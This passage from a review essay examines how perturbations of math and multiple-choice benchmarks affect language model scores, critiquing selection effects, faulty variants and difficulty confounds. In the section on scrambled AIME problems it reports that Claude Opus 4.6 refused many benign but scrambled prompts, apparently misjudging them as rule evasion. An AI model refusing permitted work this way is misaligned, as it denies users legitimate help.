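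The researchers also separated arithmetic mistakes from faulty reasoning. They had GPT-4o turn each wrong solution into a Python program that followed the same reasoning, then ran the program. If the program produced the correct answer, the model had only miscalculated or miscopied a number. Otherwise, the error counted as logical. They gave GPT-4o the numbers from the question but not its text, because it tended to correct the faulty reasoning when it had the text. They checked 200 of these classifications by hand and agreed with 197.

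| Model | Logical errors, level 1 → level 6 | Arithmetic and copying errors, level 1 → level 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.5% → 19.4% | 1.9% → 68.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.3% → 38.5% | 3.6% → 37.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.5% → 17.3% | 0.5% → 38.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% → 9.9% | 0.4% → 16.4% |
| GPT-4o | 5.1% → 5.3% | 0.1% → 5.2% |
| o3-mini (100 questions per level) | 5% → 4% | 0% → 0% |

Llama 3.2 3B's score fell from 83.6% to 11.8%, and arithmetic and copying errors account for 93% of the drop. A benchmark that grades only the final answer would show a 72-point gap even though the method needed to solve the questions had not changed.

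The rise in logical errors is harder to dismiss, since the questions require the same reasoning at every level. Gemma 2 2B's rate of logical errors was 14 points higher at level 6. But larger numbers only made correct reasoning less frequent in the small models and did not eliminate it. When Shrestha and colleagues sampled 48 answers per question from Gemma, at least one answer used correct reasoning on 92 of 100 questions at level 1 and on 94 at level 6. With a single answer per question, the figures were 74 and 59. Some of the extra errors may also come from the stories becoming absurd, as in one where a woman teaches more than three million dance classes every day.

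Shrestha and colleagues then took the calculations that the models had got wrong inside word problems and posed them alone. GPT-3.5 Turbo had failed 18 calculations at level 1, and it solved 10 of them this way. The researchers conclude that putting a calculation in a story makes it harder. However, they retested calculations that the model had just failed, and scores on items selected this way tend to rise in any new setting.

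The stronger models' scores hardly fell, but o3-mini's average answer grew from 288 tokens at level 1 to 580 at level 6, even though its error rate stayed flat. Some of the extra length comes from writing longer numbers. For reasoning models, which write out long solutions before answering, added difficulty may lengthen the answer before it lowers the score.

Newer models still lost points when the new numbers were small. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek-R1 (70B), Gemma4 (31B) and GPT-OSS (120B) on altered word problems. A program extracted the formula behind each problem, chose small new values that fit the story, and computed the new answer. Accuracy dropped by 12.16 to 25.82 points on GSM8K questions, but mostly stayed near or above 98% on MAWPS and MultiArith, whose problems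 are shorter and more regular.

The variants came only from questions that a source model had solved, so selection produces part of the drop. If a model solves a share A of the original questions, selection alone can lower its score by at most 1 − A, which is 5 points for a model at 95%. The rest of the drop could come from real sensitivity to numbers or from mistakes in the new answer keys, which the pipeline produces without human annotators. The contrast with the shorter datasets doesn't show which, because longer problems give both the tested model and the pipeline more chances to make mistakes.

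### When the old method stops working

Changing a problem so that its original method fails is a more deliberate way to make it harder. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 12 PhD students write two variants of each of 279 problems from level 5, the hardest level of MATH. Both variants change as few words as possible, but the original method solves only the simple variant, not the hard one. To write the hard variant, the students might raise the degree of a polynomial, make a number too large for trying every case, or remove a symmetry. Both variants have a different answer from the original, so a model can't score by reciting the original answer. A second annotator checked every answer, and the team rechecked each problem where o1-mini's answer differed from the key.

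| Model | Original | Simple | Hard | Change in log-odds, simple to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | −1.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | −1.0 |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% | −1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | −0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% | −1.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 26.2% | 28.7% | 14.3% | −0.9 |

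The published drops of 16.49 points for o1-mini and 12.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking compare scores on the hard variants with scores on the simple ones. Measured from the originals, the drops are 15.78 and 14.33 points. The simple variants are the better baseline because they remove most of the benefit of memorization. MetaMath-13B, an older mathematics model, solved 32.3% of the originals that came from MATH's training questions but only 7.3% of their simple variants. o1-mini scored no lower on the simple variants than on the originals, so new numbers and minor rewording don't explain its drop on the hard ones.

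Added difficulty may well explain much of the drop in scores. Huang and colleagues designed their hard variants to need harder skills, and *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also notes that its edits make the problems somewhat more complex. All 18 models scored lower on Huang's hard variants, and 17 of them lost between 0.7 and 1.6 in log-odds, whether they started at 95% or 18%. This is roughly what one would expect if the hard variants were harder for every solver.

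The errors are better evidence of another cause. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, and the task is to find the probability that three people chosen at random sit in consecutive seats. The answer is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three people present in a set order, and the first must sit beside the second and the second beside the third. The second presenter must therefore have the middle seat, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced the new condition to "three consecutive seats" and answered 1/12. It got the problem wrong in ten of 20 repeated trials, and three of those ten errors were of this kind.

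Another original problem requires all integer values of n that satisfy an equation. The hard variant changes the equation and requires only the smallest value. In 5 of 20 trials, o1-mini solved the harder equation correctly, finding 10 and 13, but reported both values, as the original problem required, instead of only 10.

To see how common this was, Huang and colleagues read 20 failures from each model on problems it had solved in an easier version. They traced 8 of o1-mini's errors (40%) and 5 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to assumptions or methods carried over from the original. With so few cases, the true share for o1-mini could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. A share of 40% would account for about 8 of the 16 points that o1-mini lost. The rest of the drop would come from other errors, such as slips in algebra, overlooked cases and gaps in mathematical knowledge.

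For all but three of the models, fewer than 10% of the errors on hard variants repeated the original problem's answer, and the solutions almost never repeated the original's text. Huang and colleagues call this pattern of errors a new form of memorisation, in which the model applies a technique it has learnt without checking that it fits the problem. People make the same mistake, so "overgeneralisation" would describe it at least as well.

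The researchers also showed the models the original problem with its solution before posing a variant. This helped nearly every model on the simple variants. On the hard ones, large proprietary models corrected 24% to 40% of their earlier errors but failed many problems they had solved before, and most models gained less than 5 points overall. The researchers attribute the new failures to the misleading example, but some would have occurred anyway. In their own repeated trials, a model might solve a given hard variant only half the time, so any change of prompt will turn some right answers wrong. A test with an unrelated worked example would have shown how many failures to expect from a change of prompt alone.

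### PutnamGAP: one plan, a new setting

The hard variants in MATH-Perturb change the method and the difficulty together. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, object to this and try to avoid it by keeping the method fixed. Their benchmark, PutnamGAP, contains all 1,051 problems set from 1938 to 2024 in the Putnam, an American competition for university students. Of these, 803 require a proof and 248 require a calculated answer.

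Each problem has five variants, four of which only rename the variables. A radius r may become `radius` (descriptive), `monument` (unrelated), `perimeterlength` (misleading) or `qzxwvtnp` (random letters). OpenAI's o3 generates the names, and a program rejects any that the problem already uses. The fifth, which Hao and colleagues call the kernel variant, changes the mathematical setting and the answer but keeps the plan of the proof.

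A rewritten problem can require much messier algebra than the original, even when the solution plan is the same. In one example, a buoy is made of a cylinder and two cones, all of the same height, and the task is to find the shape with the greatest volume for a fixed surface area. The rewrite uses one cone of half the height and counts a different part of the surface. Both solutions involve writing area and volume in terms of the radius and height, eliminating one variable, differentiating, checking the endpoints and converting the result into a ratio. But the original ends in (2/5)√5, while the rewrite ends in a cubic equation whose root is about 1.552.

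To generate a rewrite, o3 goes through five stages:

1. It breaks the official solution into claims and records which claims depend on which.
2. It replaces each claim with a general label for the method used, such as "square is never negative".
3. It swaps one mathematical object for another within limits that the problem allows.
4. It carries the change through the solution, claim by claim, with the same labels.
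5. It writes a question to match the new solution.

Five copies of o3 then judge each rewrite, which passes when all five accept it in two consecutive rounds. Of the 1,051 first drafts, 64 needed repair, and all 64 eventually passed. People audited a tenth of the accepted rewrites and found no substantive errors.

The 18 models answered each question once. Other language models graded the answers against the reference solution, and any gap in a proof counted as a failure.

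| Model | Original | Descriptive | Unrelated | Misleading | Random letters | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 75.2% | 74.3% | 72.8% | 72.9% | 63.5% |
| Grok 4 | 60.1% | 59.0% | 56.6% | 55.9% | 55.2% | 45.5% |
| o3 | 51.5% | 52.8% | 47.6% | 49.5% | 46.8% | 38.6% |
| o4-mini | 41.5% | 43.0% | 38.3% | 38.5% | 40.4% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5% | 23.0% | 22.2% | 21.7% | 21.4% | 13.8% |
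| GPT-4o | 6.5% | 6.3% | 5.3% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 3.0% |

Averaged over all 18 models, descriptive names lowered scores by 0.8 points, random letters by 3.2 and rewrites by 10.0. The renamings may have a larger effect where they change the question. They don't change it in the buoy problem, because r and h appear only in the solution, so the published record gives the same question, word for word, for the original and all four renamings.

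Newer models also show the gap. Hao and colleagues later ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a sample of 100 problems. On the 76 with a valid result for both versions, it scored 56.6% on the originals and 32.9% on the rewrites. It solved 24 problems only in their original form and 6 only as rewrites. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered the sample three times and scored between 19.5 and 26.4 points lower on the rewrites each time, so chance in a single run does not explain the gap.

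### Rewrites that go wrong

Hao and colleagues estimate that a flawed rewrite has less than a one in ten billion chance of passing their checks. The calculation assumes that the judges make mistakes independently, but all five are the same model and are likely to miss the same things. It also uses a 4% error rate taken from an audit of 25 rejected drafts, in which one decision was wrong. That audit measures how often the judges wrongly reject a sound rewrite, but the formula requires the rate at which they accept a flawed one.

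At least one accepted rewrite asks for a proof of something false. The original splits the series for eˣ into three by taking every third term, calls the results u, v and w, and asks for a proof that u³ + v³ + w³ − 3uvw = 1. The rewrite adds 1 to the first series and claims that the same expression now equals 8. This holds at x = 0, but at x = 1 the value is about 8.008. Hao and colleagues print the case as an example of o3 abandoning a plan that had worked on the original. (o3 also made a mistake of its own in a second part of the problem.)

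They print three more such cases, and each has a weakness:

- The original asks for the length of a curve. The rewrite asks for "the exact length of the segment whose end-points are" two points on a curve. o3 computed the straight-line distance between them, which is a natural reading, and the grader marked it wrong.
- Another original lets the solver choose between a problem about determinants and one about quadratic polynomials. o3 chose the polynomials, while the rewrite is about determinants, so o3 had never shown that it could carry out the plan in question.
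- A third rewrite moves a problem from the plane into n dimensions and refers to "the hyperplane" through a point at right angles to another hyperplane. From three dimensions upward, many hyperplanes fit that description.

All four are problems whose rewrites o3 failed, and faulty rewrites are bound to be more common among failures than in the whole set. The four therefore don't give an error rate for the 1,051, but they suggest that some of the 10-point drop comes from faults in the rewrites.

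### Comparing within items

Defenders of such benchmarks can argue that each variant comes from a problem the same model solved, so a model that fails the variant can't have lacked the basic knowledge. Hao and colleagues base their loss rate on this idea. It is the share of the originals a model solved whose variants it fails. They split the rate by a problem's position in the competition paper, since later problems tend to be harder. Positions 1 and 2 count as Easy, 3 and 4 as Medium, and 5 and 6 as Hard. Some early papers had a seventh and eighth problem.

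| Position in the paper | Loss rate, descriptive names | Loss rate, average of all renamings | Loss rate, rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (1–2) | 26.3% | 30.2% | 50.5% |
| Medium (3–4) | 32.7% | 36.1% | 62.6% |
| Hard (5–6) | 33.6% | 36.9% | 59.5% |
| 7–8 (few problems) | 30.0% | 37.0% | 72.0% |
| All | 30.0% | 33.8% | 57.3% |

The loss rate for descriptive names was 30%, but the net drop was only 0.8 points. The models solved 28% of the originals on average, so losing 30% of these would by itself lower their score by more than 8 points. They must have gained almost as many problems as they lost. Because of this selection effect, the loss rates greatly overstate the harm done by a change.

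The variants with descriptive names can be used to correct for this, because they are close to asking the same question again. If a harmless change already makes models fail 30% of the problems they had solved, the rewrites add about 27 percentage points to that loss. By position, they add 24 points for Easy problems, 30 for Medium and 26 for Hard, so the extra loss is large in every band and doesn't rise steadily with difficulty. With this baseline, comparing within items supports the claim that rewrites lower scores more than renamings do, but it doesn't show why.

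### Supplying the start of a solution

Hao and colleagues tried to find the cause by giving models the beginning of a solution. For each of four models, they collected problems that the model had solved in the original but failed as a variant, up to 30 for each kind of variant. The model then tried the variant again, either without help or with the beginning of an expert's solution. The excerpt stopped at the first displayed equation, or earlier if a filter found a phrase that might announce a result. For renamed problems, a third condition gave the model the beginning of its own solution to the original, with the new names filled in.

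| Variant | Solved on a second try, no help | With expert's beginning | With own beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive names | 26.7% | 44.1% | 31.4% |
| Unrelated names | 22.8% | 41.3% | 30.7% |
| Misleading names | 24.8% | 37.6% | 30.1% |
| Random letters | 23.6% | 35.3% | 22.7% |
| Rewrite | 15.8% | 23.3% | not applicable |

The expert's beginning helped with the renamed problems, where the model succeeded only with it in 90 cases and only without it in 28. For rewrites the counts were 15 and 6, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.078). Hao and colleagues conclude that failures on renamed problems are often repairable, while failures on rewrites are harder to repair with the same help.

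The data don't support a sharp contrast between renamings and rewrites. Among the pairs where the expert's beginning made any difference, it helped in practically the same proportion, 76% for renamings and 71% for rewrites, though there were only 21 such pairs for rewrites, compared with 118 for renamings. The gain was smaller for rewrites (7.5 percentage points, against 12 to 19 for renamings), but showing that the two gains differ would take a larger sample.

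The first column shows that about a quarter of the failures on renamed problems disappeared when the model tried again. Overall, the models' own beginnings did little better than retrying, so the expert's text seems to help through its content, for example by fixing the form of the answer or choosing coordinates. The expert excerpts were shorter on average, so length doesn't explain their benefit. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the four models, which did better with its own beginnings on all four renamings.

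The researchers also compared the words in successful and failed solutions. On renamed problems, failed attempts had less in common with the model's own earlier solution than successful ones did. This difference was much smaller when they compared attempts with the expert's solution. They interpret the pattern as the model departing from its own approach, although a wrong solution will usually differ from a right one by the same writer. There was no equivalent comparison with the model's own solutions for rewritten problems.

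### How much of the drop is difficulty?

Critics of these studies say that any solver does worse on a harder question, so a drop in score alone proves nothing about how models reason. The defence is that PutnamGAP keeps the plan fixed, so any drop must come from failing to apply the plan to the variant. But the same five steps can be harder to execute with other objects, as the buoy problem shows.

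To test whether the rewrites were harder, Hao and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash compare each original problem with its rewrite. It saw both solutions but was not told which problem was the original or how any model had scored. It rated 487 rewrites as harder, 27 as easier and 537 as equally difficult. On the 537 equal pairs, average accuracy fell by 3.4 points, from 21.5% to 18.1% (95% interval 2.1 to 4.8). Over all pairs it fell by 10.0 points, so accuracy on the other 514 must have fallen by about 17 points on average, which accounts for more than four-fifths of the total drop.

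The models had less score to lose on the equal pairs, because they found those originals harder. But even as a share of their original score, they lost less on the equal pairs (16%) than on the rest (nearly half). Critics are therefore right that harder variants explain most of the headline drop.

They are only partly right, since 17 of the 18 models also did worse on the pairs rated equally difficult. It is less clear how much of that drop comes from failing to transfer a plan. On the same problems, the most damaging kind of renaming lowered scores by 2.0 points, which leaves 1.4 points for the change of setting. Faulty rewrites could account for some of that, and a language model's difficulty ratings are imprecise. In a separate check, Hao and colleagues kept only the 333 pairs in which the lengths of the question and solution had changed little, and scores on those dropped by 5.6 points.

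Memorization may also contribute to the drop. Scores fell by 12.1 points on rewrites of the 518 problems that an earlier public dataset had covered, and by 7.7 points on rewrites of the other 533. This fits with models remembering some of the better-known originals, although the two groups may also differ in difficulty.

The most direct way to check whether the variants are harder is to test people on them, but researchers rarely do. PutnamGAP has no human scores, and the people tested on GSM-Plus found it too easy for any difference to show. A test on Putnam problems would need people who can solve about half of the originals. Each person should see only one version of a problem, because working through the original would show them how to solve the variant. If this group scored 10 points lower on the rewrites, the models' loss would need no special explanation.

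## Sensitivity to wording, layout and irrelevant text

Paraphrases, typing errors, layout changes and irrelevant sentences don't change a problem's answer or the method for solving it, so harder mathematics can't explain a lower score on the edited problems. The drop reflects brittleness, unless the model had memorised the published wording or the edit accidentally changed the question.

### Small gaps can hide many changed answers

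Suppose a model answers 100 questions in their original wording and then answers a paraphrase of each.

| | Paraphrase right | Paraphrase wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Original wrong | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 79 | 21 | 100 |

The score falls only from 80% to 79%, but 11 answers switch between right and wrong. All 11 changes matter to someone who relies on the answers and happens to use the other wording.

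*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on paraphrases of questions from GSM8K, MATH-500 and two factual benchmarks, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases. The researchers dropped any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, and ran two automatic checks that the meaning was unchanged. Scores typically changed by no more than 5 points, but models gave conflicting answers within as many as 47% of the groups of paraphrases. Random sampling can't explain these differences, because the researchers used deterministic decoding.

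They also compared each model's answer to the original wording with its most common answer across all wordings. The two differed for up to 23% of questions. Not all of these differences are between right and wrong, because factual answers could also count as "not attempted". On SimpleQA, GPT-3.5's two answers differed for 21.8% of questions. It got 9.1% right in the original wording and 6.8% right by its most common answer, so at most 15.9% can have switched between right and wrong.

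On GSM8K, all 13 models scored 3.3 to 6.4 points lower on the average paraphrase, although their original scores ranged from 63% to 95%. Because the loss is so uniform, it may come partly from faulty paraphrases. People who checked about 1,250 pairs of questions agreed with the automatic checks in 92% to 98% of cases. If one paraphrase in 20 changed the question's meaning, a model with an original score of 94% would lose nearly 5 points even if rewording alone did not affect it. Faghih and colleagues report that a stricter check with several judges left their conclusions unchanged.

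Irrelevant text also raises success rates on some questions and lowers them on others. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of random pseudo-words in front of questions from four benchmarks. They ran each question 20 times without this text and 20 times with it, using ten different nonsense texts, and computed the change in its success rate. The average change is the usual gap with its sign reversed, and the researchers call the average absolute change "instability".

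Chance alone would make instability positive, because two sets of 20 runs rarely give the same success rate. To estimate this effect, Zhang and colleagues drew both sets from the runs without added text, computed the instability between them, and subtracted it from the measured value. They made a similar correction to the average drop on the worst-affected tenth of questions. The table gives results for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, with the models' reasoning mode switched off.

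| Model | Score without added text | Change in score | Instability | Average drop, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 points | 10.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 points | 26.2 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 points | 19.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 points | 15.9 points |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 points | 47.3 points |

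GPT-4.1's overall score did not change, but its success rate on individual questions moved up or down by an average of 4.3 points. A small share of the questions caused most of the instability, and those questions differed from model to model. The correlation between two models' changes on MMLU-Pro averaged 0.00, so testing one model would not have shown which questions were fragile for another.

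### Separating hard items from unstable ones

When a model answers several versions of each item, evaluators can separate items that are hard for it from items on which its answers vary. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, do this by splitting the variance of its results. If the model solves item i in a share pᵢ of the versions, then

total variance = variance of pᵢ across items + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

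The first term on the right is zero if the model solves every item equally often, and the second is zero if it solves each item either always or never. The brittleness score is the second term divided by the total. Three invented models with the same accuracy show the range:

| Pattern of results | Accuracy | Variance between items | Variance within items | Brittleness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
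| Three quarters of items always solved, the rest never | 75% | 0.1875 | 0 | 0% |
| Half always solved, half solved in half of the versions | 75% | 0.0625 | 0.1250 | 67% |
| Every item solved in three quarters of the versions | 75% | 0 | 0.1875 | 100% |

Romanou and colleagues altered eight benchmarks with typing errors, layout changes, added phrases and paraphrases. The brittleness score was around 50% for most of the open models they tested and above 25% for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. They ran each version only once, so the score also includes any variation in a model's answers between runs. They therefore treat the score as an upper limit on the effect of the prompt.

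A model that guesses also gets a high brittleness score. If it picks one of four options at random each time, every pᵢ is about 25% and the score is about 100%, even though the wording has no effect. Guessing may partly explain why more than half of the variance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions answered with a single letter, came from within items. Romanou and colleagues suggest instead that many models have reached a similar level on such benchmarks, so they now differ mainly in robustness. For small models facing very hard questions, guessing seems at least as likely an explanation.

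The next table shows the accuracy lost to the most damaging edit of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Picking the worst of several noisy results somewhat overstates these losses.

| Model | Damaged words or spacing | Characters around the prompt | Added phrases | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
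| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Damaged words lowered the large models' scores nearly as much as the small model's, but the effects of the other edits varied widely between models. Adding quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by over 21 points and GPT-5's by less than one. Paraphrasing did little harm except to GPT-5. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues note that its standardised language may have made some questions easier.

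Such uneven effects can change a ranking. A single kind of edit changed the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. Some of these changes are probably swaps between models with nearly equal scores, which can also happen by chance.

### Increasing the strength of an edit

To test whether models fail gradually or suddenly as edits get stronger, Golsefid made 4,473 tests from the 100 original questions behind GSM-Symbolic, with five levels of severity for each kind of edit. For most kinds, a program assigned the level by measuring how much of the text had changed. A model's collapse point is the lowest level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the unedited questions. GPT-4o-mini got 89.3% of these right, so it collapses when it scores below 71.4%.

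| Kind of edit | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unedited questions | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Paraphrase | no collapse | no collapse | no collapse | no collapse |
| Typing errors | no collapse | no collapse | no collapse | level 2 |
| Layout | no collapse | no collapse | no collapse | no collapse |
| Irrelevant sentences | no collapse | no collapse | level 1 | no collapse |
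| Extra background | no collapse | no collapse | level 3 | no collapse |
| Conflicting instructions | level 5 | level 5 | level 2 | level 4 |

The two stronger models' performance collapsed only under the most forceful conflicting instructions. General ability doesn't explain the whole pattern, because Phi-4-mini, the weakest of the four, handled irrelevant sentences better than GPT-4o-mini did.

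The measure is coarse, because a model can lose 19% of its accuracy without collapsing. A level also means something different for each kind of edit. Each level of irrelevant sentences has about 120 tests, so a score near the threshold has a standard error of about 4 points, or more if variants of the same question tend to fail together.

Combining all the kinds of edit in one curve would misleadingly suggest that o4-mini fails suddenly under strong edits. Its score across all tests fell from 98% to 65% at level 5, but that level also includes questions with an impossible premise. A model should reject these questions, and o4-mini almost never did. Its accuracy on paraphrases and typing errors stayed close to the original.

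### Scrambled competition problems

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) changes the text much more severely, applying 13 transformations to the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. Some add "not not" before numbers and adjectives or swap words for defined substitutes. Others spell each word backwards, mix two problems letter by letter, or write the text in a zigzag across a grid. When a transformation needs decoding, the prompt explains the rule and asks the model to restore the problem before solving it.

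GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning effort, lost an average of 3% across the transformations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. The open-weight models lost up to 54% on average, and some scored zero on particular transformations. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused many of the prompts, so its loss is a poor measure of its mathematical ability. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules.

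The transformations keep the mathematics the same but add a decoding task. Golikov and colleagues call this task trivial for a person with pen and paper, which is fair for reversed words but understates the work of separating two long problems mixed letter by letter. Answers that reached the 32,000-token limit counted as wrong, so a model that used too many tokens on decoding could fail a problem it was able to solve. Asking the models only to restore the original text would show how much of the drop in scores comes from decoding.

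### Option order

Some models favour particular answer positions or letters, even though moving the correct answer from A to D does not change the problem. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) compares 41 versions of small models on 12 benchmarks. It finds that how often a model changed its answer varied with its accuracy and uncertainty, while its preference for certain letters varied with a general bias towards those letters. The same paper cites tests by Tamba on four commercial models, in which position had a detectable effect only when accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. Above that range, the models made too few errors to reveal an effect.

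Easy questions can make a model look more robust than it is. *Maya a1* (2026) tested gemma4-31b on three question sets with the answer options in every rotated order, and found that the model changed its answer on at most 2.4% of items. But the sets had only 58 to 106 items each, and the model got at least 96.6% right on each set.

Reordering the answer options can also change individual answers while barely changing the average. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) measures how often a model chooses "unknown" instead of answering questions about social bias. Using one fixed option order instead of all three rotations shifted the overall rate by only 0.21 points, but on 7.8% of the items, whether the model answered or declined depended on the order alone.

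Stronger models are less sensitive to the position of answer options, but still affected by it. In a test where models chose between answers to questions about videos, *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found that a weak model, Phi-3.5, favoured early options over the last ones. GPT-5.6 Sol showed a narrower version of the same pattern.

### "None of the other answers"

Some researchers replace the correct option with "None of the other answers". If the rolls question offers 14, 18, 22 and 42, and this phrase replaces 18, a solver who has calculated 18 should choose the phrase. In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024), no model except GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini got more than 48.5% right in any of the settings tested.

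Supporters of the method argue that it removes the chance to recognise a familiar answer without changing the question or the knowledge it requires. The title of that paper suggests that a model may go wrong by choosing the least incorrect option without checking whether any option is right.

The argument works for a question with one provable answer, but many medical questions ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step. The correct answer to these is the best of the options listed, and if "none" replaces it, a doctor could defend the second-best. Choosing "none" then requires judging how good an answer has to be, which the original question didn't ask for, so the replacement changes the task.

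Even on questions that require calculation, a wrong choice does not necessarily indicate bad reasoning. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) reports that models often chose the number nearest to their own result instead of the special option. People who suspect they have made an arithmetic mistake might do the same. The role of such options has long been disputed in human testing, as *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) points out.

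Test design can also distort scores. *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics* (2024) replaced the correct option in every question of a medical physics exam with "None of the above". This version wasn't given to people, who would soon have noticed that the phrase was always right. The models received one question at a time, so they couldn't detect the pattern. A model could still have scored 100% by always choosing the phrase, or zero by never choosing it, regardless of its ability in physics.

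A fairer test also includes questions where "None of these" is a wrong answer. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) tested open models of up to 14 billion parameters on both kinds of question. When the phrase replaced a wrong option, most models did slightly better on three of the four benchmarks, perhaps because they had one fewer tempting answer to reject. When it replaced the correct option, scores on the same three fell sharply. The models therefore had trouble choosing the phrase, since its presence alone did not lower their scores.

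The fourth benchmark, MUSR, showed the opposite pattern. Many of its questions have only two or three options, and on these the models tended to choose "None of these" regardless of the other options. Their scores rose when that was the correct answer and fell when it was wrong. A preference for or against the phrase can therefore raise or lower the score without any change in reasoning.

### Possible mechanisms

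One proposed cause is tokenisation. A common word is often a single token, while a misspelled one may break into several unfamiliar pieces. This fits the losses from damaged words in *Brittlebench* and the results on scrambled AIME problems, where scores fell most when the transformation split words into letters. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along rows, which leaves many words readable, and 65% when it ran up and down columns. But text in columns also takes more work to decode, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tokenisation.

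Models may also learn to associate certain phrasings with certain methods or answers. The evidence is strongest for option letters, where researchers can measure a preference directly. It is weaker for ordinary wording, because paraphrases lowered the scores of most models in *Brittlebench* by less than one point, and the drop should be much larger if familiar phrasing were essential.

Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, added a single word to a question and looked for changes inside three small models. Parts of the network that responded to the added word became more active, while parts associated with the core reasoning became less active. Accuracy fell alongside these changes, but that doesn't show that they caused the drop.

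A third explanation is diluted attention. At each step, a model distributes a fixed total of attention over the text so far, so irrelevant text can take attention away from the question. Golikov and colleagues tested this without scrambling any text, by having models solve several unrelated problems in one answer and grading only the last one. All the open-weight models did worse as the number of earlier problems grew. In the middle and later layers of the models they examined, 10% to 16.5% of the attention went to those earlier problems while the model worked on the last one. These measurements don't establish that the spread of attention causes the errors. Diluted attention should also mostly lower scores, but the pseudo-words in Zhang and colleagues' experiment helped on some questions about as much as they hurt on others.

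Uncertainty more naturally explains why the changes go in both directions. If a model is about equally likely to choose either of two answers, almost any disturbance can change which one it picks. Zhang and colleagues found that success rates changed more on questions where the model was already unsure, and that its uncertainty did not predict the direction of the change. The link was modest, with a rank correlation of 0.21 when they measured uncertainty and change in separate runs, so uncertainty is only part of the explanation.

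Nobody can yet reliably tell from a model's internals whether it would still solve a problem if the problem were changed. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets this as a competition task, using variants of olympiad problems. On an 8-billion-parameter model, a classifier that used the model's internal representations was right 58% of the time, and one that used signs of confidence during reasoning was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

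### How much remains in the strongest models

Many of the larger drops come from tests that force a model to answer immediately. Shimgekar and colleagues added one polite, random or insulting word to each of 900 questions and allowed only a one-token answer. A random word such as "banana" lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy from 64.7% to 60.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 59.1% to 45.9%. In six of the seven models, random words lowered accuracy more than the worst insults did, although the researchers emphasise the effect of insults. When the models could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not significant.

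Reasoning before answering doesn't always help this much. Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step on questions with typing errors, missing common words or extra spaces. Its accuracy improved, but the average loss from these edits fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) cites mixed results on whether longer reasoning reduces the effect of option order.

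The strongest recent models lose close to nothing on average when questions are paraphrased in ordinary ways or irrelevant text is added. GPT-5 lost almost nothing on Singh and colleagues' GSM8K paraphrases at its medium reasoning setting, so its 5.7-point loss in *Brittlebench* is probably due largely to the minimal reasoning setting and different benchmarks used there. Adding 10,000 tokens of nonsense changed GPT-5.5's score by no more than 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks, even with reasoning switched off.

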